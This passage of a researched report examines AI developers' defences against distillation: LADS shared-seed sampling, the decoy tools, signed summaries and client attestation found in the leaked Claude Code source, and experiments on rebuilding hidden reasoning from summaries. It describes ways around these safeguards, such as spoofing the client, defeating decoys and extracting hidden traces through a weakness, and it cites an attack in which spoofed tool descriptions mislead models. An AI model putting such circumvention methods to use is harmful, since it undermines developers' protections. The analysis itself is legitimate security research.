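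The number of bans doesn't show how much data copiers failed to get, because it rises both when detection improves and when copiers open more accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that "early evidence" suggests a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the amount of data harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carried a Reuters story, gives the same range but applies it specifically to the amount of reasoning text that copiers extract.

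The figure covers Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic attributes the drop to a group of measures, including restrictions on access to that reasoning and classifiers that screen individual requests, but doesn't say how much bans contributed. The figure also doesn't show whether copiers now collect less finished code or fewer records of tool use, which the assistant still has to give to every user.

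Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. This is closer to a measure of how much data copiers were denied, and it is large next to Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns in the February disclosure. But the two figures may not be comparable, because refused traffic could include prompts as well as answers. A copier who is blocked on one account and succeeds on another is also only delayed.

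Anthropic says the refusals cost it meaningful revenue. According to 许, the company acknowledges that defences are expensive and that distillers are paying customers, so the easiest course for a developer is to do nothing. It wants other developers and platforms to adopt defences too, because copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Zhipu did this when it gave up on Claude Fable.

### Making extra accounts less useful

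Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), which is designed to give all of a copier's accounts much the same answers, even though there may be hundreds of them. It doesn't need to identify the copier.

The method relies on the random choice of tokens. When the software picks the next token, it uses a number from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same stream. Normally, each request gets a new seed. Under LADS, the developer's server does the following for each request:

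1. It assigns the prompt to one of many groups of similar prompts, called buckets.
2. It adds one to a count of how many prompts this account has sent in that bucket.
3. It uses a secret function to turn the bucket's number and the count into a seed.
4. It generates the answer with that seed and the unaltered model.

An account that asks the same thing twice gets a different seed the second time because its count has gone up. Two accounts that each ask for the first time get the same seed, so they get identical answers if their prompts are identical.

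Take the earlier example in which a model gave 60% to a minus sign, 30% to a closing bracket and 10% to a plus sign. Say the software picks the minus sign when the random number is below 0.6, the bracket between 0.6 and 0.9, and the plus sign above that. Three accounts each send the same prompt twice:

| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.35: minus; 0.72: bracket | 0.11: minus; 0.94: plus | 0.58: minus; 0.66: bracket |
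| LADS | 0.35: minus; 0.72: bracket | 0.35: minus; 0.72: bracket | 0.35: minus; 0.72: bracket |

Each account, taken alone, receives two independent samples drawn fairly from the model's probabilities, which is what "lossless" means in the name. But if a copier pools the three accounts, only two of the six samples they paid for are independent.

Diao and colleagues analyse the effect on the student through its generalisation gap, the difference between its average loss on the training data and on new data of the same kind. In the simplest version of LADS, everyone sends the same prompt, K accounts send T requests each, and a standard theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ

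gap ≤ 2Rₙ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent samples, B is the largest possible loss, and Rₙ measures how easily the student could fit random noise in n examples. For many kinds of model, Rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the whole bound does too. Ordinary sampling gives n = KT, while LADS gives n = T.

If a copier sends 100 requests from each of 100 accounts, ordinary sampling gives them 10,000 independent samples, while LADS gives them only 100. This makes the bound on the gap ten times larger. To get 10,000 independent samples under LADS, the copier would have to send 10,000 requests from each account, which is easy to catch with a usage limit. LADS makes usage limits more effective because the copier can no longer make up for a low limit by adding accounts.

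When a copier sends many different prompts, as real copiers do, the bound depends on NT, where N is the number of buckets the prompts fall into, plus extra terms for differences between prompts in the same bucket. The authors expect a substantial effect when N is much smaller than K. They also call the degradation provable, which is a little too strong, because the theorem limits how large the gap can be, and a higher limit does not by itself prove a larger gap. Earlier results show that such bounds are close to the truth in the simplest case, but for realistic prompts the case for LADS rests on experiments.

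### The tests of LADS

In the coding experiments, Diao and colleagues took prompts from Code Alpaca, a public set of programming exercises, and had the teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, write nine rephrasings of each. The teacher then answered all ten versions with reasoning mode off. In the LADS condition, prompts in the same bucket shared a seed with probability 0.7, to imitate a developer who sorts prompts imperfectly. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The mathematics experiments used the same design with two other students.

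| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH (mathematics) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |

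LADS reduced the benefit of copying in every case, but the student models kept more than half of their gains. The reductions on GSM8K given in the paper's text are larger than its table supports. The 44% figure for HumanEval is rough because it is based on a single student model and a difference of about 11 problems between the two training sets.

The experiment's design also favours LADS, because collecting ten answers to every exercise creates a lot of repetition. If all ten answers were the same, the copier would still have one good answer to each exercise, as they would from asking once. LADS removes the benefit of repeating a question but does little against a copier who asks a new question each time. Repeated sampling is useful in coding, because the copier can run tests and keep the attempts that pass. But the campaigns that relayed real customers' requests had a large supply of different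 questions.

Another experiment tested LADS on image generation, with a million requests spread over 50 accounts. Quality was measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance, on which lower scores are better. With the larger of two teachers, the student scored 8.5 under ordinary sampling and 29.8 under full LADS. When the sharing of random numbers and the accuracy of the buckets were both reduced to 0.7, the student scored 9.2, barely worse than with no defence. At 0.9 it scored 21.1. The protection therefore weakened quickly as the two settings were lowered, although the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible.

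### Where LADS could fail

The theory assumes that a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in the answer when the random numbers stay the same, which isn't always true of text. Suppose the shared random number is 0.60, and a slight rewording moves the probability of the minus sign from 61% to 59%. One account gets the minus sign and the other gets the bracket, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. In a coding session, the prompt also contains the files and test results from each user's machine and grows with every turn, so two sessions could diverge within a few steps. The language experiments used single questions and answers, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain in full coding sessions.

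Smaller buckets group prompts that are more alike, so the answers within each bucket match more closely, but fewer of a copier's prompts land in the same bucket and share a seed. Diao and colleagues expect LADS to work best against copiers who concentrate on one narrow task, and less well against those who want a model's general abilities. Software engineering on real repositories probably falls somewhere in between.

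The LADS paper also acknowledges that a copier who worked out how the developer sorts prompts could arrange requests to avoid the shared seeds. It says this would be difficult, but that the difficulty is not a formal guarantee. LADS also does not protect against copying through a single account, because answers to the same account are independent by design. The paper leaves that case to usage limits and detectors.

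The method appears to take little computation to run. The developer converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the nearest bucket, and keeps a count for each bucket that an account has used. Existing search software can find the nearest bucket in milliseconds, even among billions of entries. A company that also sells its model through cloud platforms would have to use the same buckets and secret function on all of them. Otherwise, a copier's accounts on different platforms would again receive independent answers.

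### The cost to other users

Account checks are most likely to wrongly flag legitimate users who share network addresses or payment methods. A university or large company may put thousands of people behind a few addresses, and a team may pay for all its accounts with one card. These accounts look like a small proxy network to a detector that links accounts by address and payment. Their prompts will also look repetitive if an employer gives everyone the same template. A developer can reduce such errors by requiring several signs together before it acts, but this makes copiers harder to catch.

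Legitimate resellers have a similar problem, since their traffic is heavy because they pass on requests from many customers. If the developer demands details about each customer, the reseller has to collect and hand over data that it might otherwise have removed for good reasons. Banning a proxy network also cuts off its ordinary customers, some of whom are presumably programmers who wanted a cheaper assistant or one they could not buy in their country.

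Detecting copying reduces privacy even for customers who are never flagged. A developer must examine the prompts, timing and payments of all its customers, and sharing the results with other companies and governments spreads some of that information further. LADS needs less information, since it works without sharing anything between companies, but it still records how often each account has asked about each kind of topic.

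The shared randomness has side effects. Diao and colleagues note that researchers who evaluate a model by sending equivalent prompts from many accounts would see less variety than the model really produces, and they suggest that developers offer such users a separate, approved form of access. Two coworkers who each ask for a fresh solution to the same bug might get the same one, mistakes included, and take the agreement as confirmation. If someone asks the assistant to invent a password, a stranger who sends the same prompt from another account could receive the same password.

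## What protections did the leaked Claude Code source reveal?

Developers rarely describe their defences in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, but at the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's client, the part of the assistant that runs on the user's computer. Programmers who read the code found a request for decoy tools, a scheme for hiding what the model writes between tool calls, and a check that requests came from the genuine program. Only the client leaked, so the code shows what Claude Code sent to Anthropic's servers but not what the servers did with it.

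### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. Like most companies that sell closed software, it minifies the code before release. A tool joins the source files, deletes the comments and shortens the names, so that a function called "retryAfterTimeout" might become "q". The program runs as before but is hard to read. For debugging, the same tool can produce a source map, a file that links the minified code back to the original.

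Anthropic left a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it and posted a link to the source, which came to over 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). It was the second such mistake, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025.

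The leak gave competitors the harness, along with about two dozen unreleased features and the engineers' comments. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Nobody could therefore use it to run Claude on their own machines.

The comments were probably the most useful part of the leak, because minified code shows what a program does but not why. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a new model that ended its turn about 10% of the time when a tool finished without any output, leaving the user with nothing. Anthropic's engineers fixed this by inserting a short note that the tool had completed. The fix is trivial to copy, but a competitor without the comment might have spent days finding the cause. But such fixes are often specific to one model, so a competitor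 with a different model may not need them.

### Takedowns and rewrites

Copies spread across GitHub, the main code-sharing site, within hours. Users had made more than 40,000 forks (personal copies of a repository) by the time Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law.

The notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, GitHub did this because Anthropic had alleged that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Many of the disabled repositories contained no leaked code and were copies of a public repository that Anthropic maintains for bug reports and fixes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one belonged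 to a programmer known as Theo, who had only proposed an edit to a skill (a file of instructions for the assistant). Anthropic had the wider takedown reversed. The 8,100 figure is often reported as the number of takedown notices, including in the title of *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), but it is the number of repositories disabled.

Takedowns were less effective against rewrites. Programmer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the harness in Python as claw-code, which gained 100,000 GitHub stars (similar to likes) in one day, according to O'Reilly. It was still available when Heise's *Claude Code Leak* appeared some weeks later.

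It is unsettled whether such a rewrite infringes copyright. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team writes a specification from the original, and a second team that has never seen the original builds the new version from it. This used to take months, but Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* notes that an AI assistant can now do it overnight, and that no court has ruled on the practice. Jin started from a copy of the leaked code, which makes it harder to argue that the rewrite was clean-room. But Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and Heise notes that US courts have refused copyright for works made entirely by AI. Anthropic may therefore hold copyright in less of Claude Code than its takedowns implied.

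### Decoy tools

The protection that attracted the most attention was a field labelled "anti-distillation", which the client could add to its requests with the value "fake_tools". It seems intended to mix false material into the data collected by anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a student model.

The client added the field only if the release included the feature, the user was running the command-line version with a direct connection to Anthropic, and Anthropic had switched the feature on remotely. The remote switch was off by default. The leaked code doesn't show whether Anthropic ever turned it on for customers.

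The leaked source also doesn't show what the server did in response, and published accounts disagree. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* says the server inserted false tool calls into Claude's responses. Engineer's Codex and the security company Trend Micro instead describe false tool definitions, which Engineer's Codex says went into the system prompt.

If the server adds fake tool definitions to the prompt after the request has left the user's computer, someone recording traffic on that computer would see them only if Claude called one of the fake tools or repeated its instructions. The fake tools might still mislead someone who asked Claude to list its tools to copy the harness.

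If the server instead puts fake tool calls into the responses, the copier records them, but honest users receive them too. The leaked client returned an error whenever the model called a tool the client did not have, so users would have seen the assistant fail for no apparent reason and would probably have complained. Anthropic may have planned something subtler, such as decoy tools with a hidden instruction telling Claude never to call them, but nothing in the client confirms this.

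The main weakness was that the server relied on a signal from the client, which runs on a computer that the copier controls. The protection also covered only one of several ways to reach Claude. Engineer's Codex repeats an estimate that a determined team could get around both the decoys and the signed summaries within an hour, and suggests that the stronger deterrent is legal. An hour may be too short for a team that had never seen the source, but the leak made the source public.

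### Would decoys harm a student?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a student model on trajectories containing decoy tools. Researchers have tested poisoned answers, but those change the teacher model's writing about the task, and a student learns directly from that writing.

The student is trained only on what the teacher wrote, so it would not learn to reproduce a false tool definition in the prompt. But if Claude's recorded sessions contained calls to an invented tool, such as "find_related_tests", the student would learn to make those calls too. They would return errors in the copier's harness, where no such tool exists. The student might recover from an error and lose only one step, but if the false calls were frequent, it could lose many more.

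*The Real Cost of AI Engineering* likewise says that how well the method works depends on the proportion of noise, but gives no measurements. The noise would also have to survive the copier's filtering. False tools may be easy to recognise, because anyone can install the client that lists the real ones. Copiers already check their data for countermeasures, according to the joint advisory by the US agencies.

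Anthropic has provided no evidence either way. Its statement about the leak dealt with the packaging mistake, and its later claim of a reduction in harvested data was about hidden reasoning. Public sources also do not clearly show what became of the feature. The programmer Thereallo analysed a June version of Claude Code and found a different measure against distillation, but did not mention decoy tools. The available evidence shows only that Anthropic built the client's half of a decoy system.

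### Signed summaries between tool calls

Claude often writes a sentence or two between tool calls to explain what it has found and what it will do next. These passages link one action to the next, which makes them useful to a copier. A comment in the leaked code described a way to hide them:

1. The server holds back the text that Claude writes between two tool calls.
2. It summarises the text and sends the client only the summary, with a cryptographic signature.
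3. The client returns the signed summary with its next request.
4. The server restores the original text, so that Claude can continue from what it actually wrote.

For example, Claude might write, "All three tests fail because the refresh function compares seconds with milliseconds." The user might see only "Found the likely cause in the refresh function." Anyone recording the session would get the summary and the code edit, but not the diagnosis.

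According to the comment, this works the same way as the protection for Claude's reasoning. The client code doesn't show how the server restores the original text. A signature normally proves only that nobody has altered a message, so the server must either store the text or send it to the client encrypted.

Anthropic described the feature as a proof of concept and limited it to its own staff while it measured the effects on speed and capacity. Speed is a concern because the server can't summarise a passage until Claude has finished writing it, and producing the summaries also takes computing power. If Anthropic released the feature, users would wait longer for less informative updates, and might take longer to notice that the assistant had misunderstood the task.

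Another problem is that the signatures are valid only for the login that produced them, so the client has to delete the signed passages if the user logs in again during a session. It also deleted them for Anthropic's staff when a request failed and the service switched to another model. In either case, Claude has to continue without some of its earlier text.

Critics considered server-side summarising weak partly because it covered no outside users. The design is stronger than the decoys, because if the server summarised the text for every customer, a copier could not recover the original just by changing the client. But the copier would still get the rest of the trajectory, and no published test shows how much worse a student model performs when only this text is missing from its training data.

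### Checking for the genuine client

The third mechanism was client attestation, a check that a request comes from the genuine Claude Code program. The JavaScript part of the client put placeholder characters in each request. Just before the request left the computer, a lower-level, compiled part of the program replaced them with a hash, a short computed value. The server could then check whether the hash was correct. Anthropic probably computed the hash in compiled code because it is harder to read and change than JavaScript.

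The check worked only in versions built with the feature, and Anthropic could turn it off remotely. Nobody could tell from the client code alone whether the server refused requests with a wrong value or just recorded them. Engineer's Codex says the hash cryptographically proves that a request is genuine. That claim is too strong, because everything needed to compute the value is in a program that Anthropic gives to its users, and someone with enough time and skill can work out the calculation. The check makes Claude Code harder to imitate, and a company can maintain that difficulty by changing the calculation often.

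Even perfect attestation would do little against distillation, because it identifies the program, not the person using it. A copier can buy a subscription and collect trajectories with Claude Code itself. Attestation is better suited to stopping other companies' programs from using Claude Code subscriptions, and Anthropic was already in a dispute over such use when the code leaked.

### The dispute over OpenCode

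OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies. Until January 2026, users could connect it to a Claude subscription, because OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, an account by a programmer who uses both programs, gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Anthropic blocks the use of Claude subscriptions in OpenCode and similar programs, without notice |
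| February | Anthropic adds the restriction to its consumer terms, and OpenAI lets subscribers use Codex through OpenCode |
| 19 March | OpenCode removes its support for Claude subscriptions after legal demands from Anthropic |
| 4 April | Anthropic formally ends subscription coverage for third-party programs |
| 13 May | Anthropic announces monthly credits of $20 to $200 for use outside Claude Code, starting on 15 June |

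Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat. He argued that third-party programs caused errors Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. He acknowledged that Anthropic's filters had automatically banned some accounts by mistake.

Cost was probably at least as important. A Claude Max subscription costs up to $200 a month, and *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* estimates that a subscriber who ran agents continuously through another program could use $1,000 to $5,800 worth of computing at Anthropic's normal prices. Customers who paid those prices could use OpenCode with Claude throughout the dispute.

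People could therefore still collect Claude's outputs with OpenCode after the block, but someone who had been using a subscription that heavily would have to pay 5 to 29 times more for them. The increase could matter to a copier who needs millions of exchanges, but it would matter less to one who uses Claude Code instead of OpenCode or buys from a reseller. The Washington Post found subscriptions that can cost $100 a month on sale for as little as $12, according to Ars Technica (2026).

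Engineer's Codex suggests that the hash in the leaked code was one of the ways Anthropic blocked OpenCode, which is plausible but unconfirmed by Anthropic. Legal pressure eventually settled the dispute. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, wrote that his team had tried to persuade Anthropic to support other clients "but they sent lawyers", as quoted in *Anthropic Sends Lawyers to OpenCode, Killing Claude Max Plugin*.

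### How much of a harness can stay secret?

Anthropic had tried to keep Claude Code's harness closed well before the leak. A takedown notice from Anthropic (2025) shows that it was already acting against copies on GitHub in March 2025. Its terms also forbid companies that run Claude Code in hosted environments from modifying the program or reselling access to Claude.

But minified code still exposes prompts. A minifier can rename functions, but it can't reword a prompt without changing what the model reads. More than six months before the leak, Zechner (2025) built *cchistory*, a tool to track changes to Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions between versions. Anthropic could hide these instructions only by adding them on its own servers. It does publish the system prompts for its chat products, and Willison (2026) calls it the only major AI lab to do so.

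OpenAI and Google publish the source code of Codex and Gemini CLI, so a packaging error like Anthropic's would have revealed much less about either tool. Both companies can still protect what happens on their servers, as OpenAI does by encrypting Codex's reasoning. But a check inside an open client would be hard to keep secret, because people could read its code.

A company that publishes its client can still refuse to accept others. In February 2026, Google restricted the accounts of subscribers who used Gemini through a third-party program called OpenClaw. OpenAI instead allowed Codex subscriptions in OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode. It gained customers whom Anthropic had annoyed, but also took on the cost of heavy users. Its choice suggests that companies close the harness more for commercial reasons than out of technical necessity.

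### What users lose

Two days after the leak became public, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code with another hidden measure. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) found that the program could make tiny changes to the line in the system prompt that tells Claude the date. It changed the apostrophe if the user was connecting through an address associated with a Chinese company, an AI lab or a reseller, and the date format if the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. Users were unlikely to notice the changes, but Anthropic's servers could read them.

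The release notes did not mention the feature, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. After Thereallo and others drew attention to it at the end of June, Shihipar described it as an experiment against resellers and distillation. He said Anthropic had since introduced "stronger mitigations", which he did not specify, and would remove the feature in the next release.

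The marker affected only people who sent their requests to Anthropic through another server. These included resellers, but also companies with an internal gateway and researchers with unusual set-ups. Thereallo argues that a serious copier could easily avoid it, so it mostly caught ordinary programmers. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field, which copiers would have noticed more easily. But the hidden version lasted only three months and damaged trust in a program that can read users' files and run commands. Alibaba banned Claude Code over the matter, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

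A changed apostrophe is unlikely to affect the quality of Claude's work, but decoy tools might. Models choose tools largely by reading their descriptions, so false descriptions can mislead them. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, wrote descriptions for malicious tools and refined them using feedback from another model. Their attack succeeded in up to 92% of attempts. A developer's decoys would be far less harmful, since the developer wants its own model to ignore them. But the experiment shows that a model won't always ignore a false tool when a genuine one is available.

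Decoys could also make sessions slower and more expensive if they changed partway through. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the start of each prompt to avoid reading it again at every turn. Almost any change to that part makes the copy useless, with a loss of 50,000 to 70,000 tokens according to comments in the leaked code. A developer would therefore have to keep the same decoys throughout a session, which would make them easier for a copier to recognise. If Claude called a decoy by mistake, the user would get an error about a tool that appears nowhere in their settings and would have no way to find out where it came from.

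## Does showing only a summary of the model's reasoning help?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide their models' reasoning traces and show users summaries instead. The full traces make better training data. In an experiment by Anthropic, a student model trained on Claude's full traces solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. But research on mathematics suggests that copiers can recover much of what the summaries hide if they rebuild the missing steps and then train the student further with reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have published the same test on code.

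### Why the reasoning is worth copying

A finished answer shows a student little of the reasoning that led to it. In the session that repaired auth.ts, the edit might change a single line, while the reasoning before it might include ruling out an expired login, finding that two functions use different units of time, and checking which other files depend on them. A student trained only on the edit has to learn to get from three failing tests to the right line without seeing the steps between. In the full trace, each step follows from the one before, so the student can learn a way of narrowing down causes that also works on other bugs.

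DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025. According to *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026), DeepSeek had its R1 model write around 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and self-corrections. It filtered them for correctness and readability, then trained open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them, without reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum now calls reasoning traces a prime target for copiers.

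When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning trace and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full in February 2025, but switched to summaries with Claude 4 that May. Google made the same change to Gemini 2.5 that month.

### Anthropic's test on code

Anthropic reported its experiment in October 2026. Both students started from a pretrained Claude model that had not been fine-tuned into an assistant. The student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, equivalent to 402 of its 500 tasks. The student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, or 359 tasks. Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6%, according to the software company Vellum, so the student trained on summaries ended up about twice as far behind its teacher as the other student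 did.

The difference of 8.6 points is probably real, because with 500 tasks, the random choice of tasks would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. But two training runs on the same data can also give different results, and a single pair of scores doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

The gap also doesn't show what share of copying's benefit the summaries removed, because that depends on how the pretrained model would have scored without distillation. If it would have scored 30% (an invented figure), full traces added 50.4 points and summaries added 41.8, a loss of 17%. If it would have scored 60%, the loss would be 42%. A model fresh from pretraining may barely be able to operate a harness, so its score would be near zero and the loss near 11%. For a copier, a more useful comparison would be with a student trained on the copier's own data, since no competitor would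 release a model straight from pretraining.

If the students also saw Claude's tool calls and edits, as a real copier would, part of the 71.8% may come from those rather than from the summaries. Training a third student on the same sessions with all the reasoning removed would separate the two effects.

The choice of student matters too. Anthropic used one Claude model to copy another, whereas a copier has to start from a different, probably weaker model. A weaker student might depend more on seeing every step, so summaries would protect Claude better than the experiment suggests. But it might also be less able to follow Claude's full reasoning, which would shrink the difference between training on full reasoning and training on summaries.

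Anthropic appears to have measured the student models straight after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues say the same of the tests in section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and of all the earlier academic work they know of on distillation defences. They consider this a serious flaw, because a real copier would probably keep training the student.

### Why a copier would add RL

A company that can collect millions of exchanges through false accounts can probably also afford RL, and many developers already combine distillation with RL. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1, for example, used three cycles of distillation followed by RL.

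To find out which method works best, Javaheri and colleagues trained eight small models from three families on mathematics questions. RL alone beat distillation alone on seven of them. The exception was a model specialised in mathematics that tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. RL reinforced this habit, but distillation removed it because the teacher never used code.

They also tried distillation followed by RL on the five models with up to 3 billion parameters, the largest they had the resources to train this way. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

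| Student | Before training | Distillation only | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The combination scored higher every time, but distilling first added 6 to 7 points for the Llama and Gemma students and only about 1 point or less for the Qwen students. A copier whose model already does well under RL may gain little from anyone's reasoning traces, at least on problems of this kind.

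The advantage probably comes from problems that the student could almost never solve on its own. RL can only reward a correct answer if the student produces one. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training allows it eight attempts (again, invented numbers). The chance of at least one success is 0.8%, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate to 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success rises to 57%, and RL can then train the student to solve the problem reliably.

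The researchers measured this with pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. RL improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but for large k, distillation improved pass@k more.

The mathematics of the two methods may explain why. Averaged over many answers from the teacher, the distillation loss differs only by a constant from

D(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher(y) ln [p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)]

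where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Take a problem with two correct methods, each of which the teacher uses half the time. A student that uses the first method 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time has a D of 1.6, and D grows without limit as that 1% shrinks. Distillation therefore pushes the student to keep every method the teacher uses, including ones it carries out badly.

RL with a small bonus for variety is equivalent to minimising the same formula with the student and teacher swapped, and with an imaginary perfect teacher in place of the real one. For the student above, the swapped formula gives 0.64, and dropping the second method would raise it only to 0.69. RL therefore lets a student settle on the method it does best, but does little to preserve rare ones. Javaheri and colleagues prove both equivalences, but describe the link to their pass@k results as speculative.

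### Rebuilding the reasoning from a summary

If RL is what makes a student reliable, the traces it learns from first may not need to be exact, as long as they let it start solving harder problems. A copier could therefore have another model use the summary and the answer to write plausible missing steps, even if they differ from what the teacher wrote.

Javaheri and colleagues first tested this on an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, to which they had full access. One model shortened the teacher's traces to a list of steps with key results but no full derivations. A second, much weaker model expanded the list into a worked solution. They chose Llama-3.2-3B as the student, partly because a copier's model usually comes from a different family than the teacher. In the table below, GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the other two benchmarks are harder.

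| Training | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then RL | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

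Before RL, the summaries seem to offer some protection, since the student does worse on all three benchmarks with rebuilt traces than with the original ones. After RL, the difference disappears on the two harder benchmarks, where both students average just under 22%, compared with 16% for RL alone. Someone who tested this defence only before RL would have overestimated it.

Summaries did the most damage on GSM8K, where the student trained on rebuilt traces finished 12 points behind the student trained on full traces and 4 points behind one that had only had RL. The researchers base their main comparison on harder problems, arguing that copiers want help with what their models can't already do. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the GSM8K result. A second round of distillation and RL made up the loss on GSM8K but opened a gap of about 2 points on the harder benchmarks, in favour of full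 traces. The full traces may therefore contain something that the rebuilt ones lack, with an effect that appears only after more training.

Two further tests help explain the benefit. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions added nothing to RL, so the useful information came from the teacher. When the student trained directly on the summaries, its early improvement disappeared after RL. The summaries therefore contained enough information to help a student, but not in a form it could use well.

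### Tests on Claude, GPT and Gemini

Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries each company returns to its customers. For comparison, they also obtained the full hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through a weakness another group had found. Google had already fixed the weakness, so they could not make this comparison for Gemini.

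After RL, the Llama student performed about as well with rebuilt traces as with real ones from Claude and GPT. On the two harder benchmarks, it averaged 20.7% with Claude's real traces and 19.6% with GPT-5 mini's, compared with 16% through RL alone. On GSM8K, rebuilt traces did somewhat worse than real ones for GPT-5 mini, but better for Claude.

All three companies approved publication of the results. The researchers think copiers may already be doing something similar. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning but did not say how well this had worked.

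Zhang and colleagues had already shown in 2026 that rebuilding could work without RL. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Zhang's method was more elaborate because it trained a model specifically to turn summaries back into full traces. A student with 7 billion parameters improved from 68.4% to 76.0% on MATH500 after training on the rebuilt traces, which were much more useful than the unmodified summaries and answers. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173.

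Allouah and colleagues trained student models directly on summaries from commercial models, without rebuilding the original reasoning. They gave every example the same weight, and the students still recovered what the paper calls "nontrivial capability". A copier who selected the most useful examples would presumably do better.

These findings have large caveats. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, their students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the results on rebuilt traces come from a single Llama model. Qwen students performed the same after RL whether they had learned from full traces, rebuilt traces or no traces. Two other models were too weak for the method to work. A real copier would use a far larger model, which might be better at filling in missing steps or might need the teacher's exact reasoning on much harder problems.

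### Code without RL, mathematics with it

The lack of RL in Anthropic's test could explain why its result seems to conflict with the mathematics results, but OpenAI has since reported a test on code that did include RL. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, then gave them a light round of RL. Students trained on exact traces still outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, though O'Shei doesn't say by how much. OpenAI's original report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, presents protecting exact traces as a security matter because the same skills can serve attackers and defenders.

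| Test | Tasks | Compared with full traces | RL afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Software issues | Summaries | Apparently none | Full traces better by 8.6 points |
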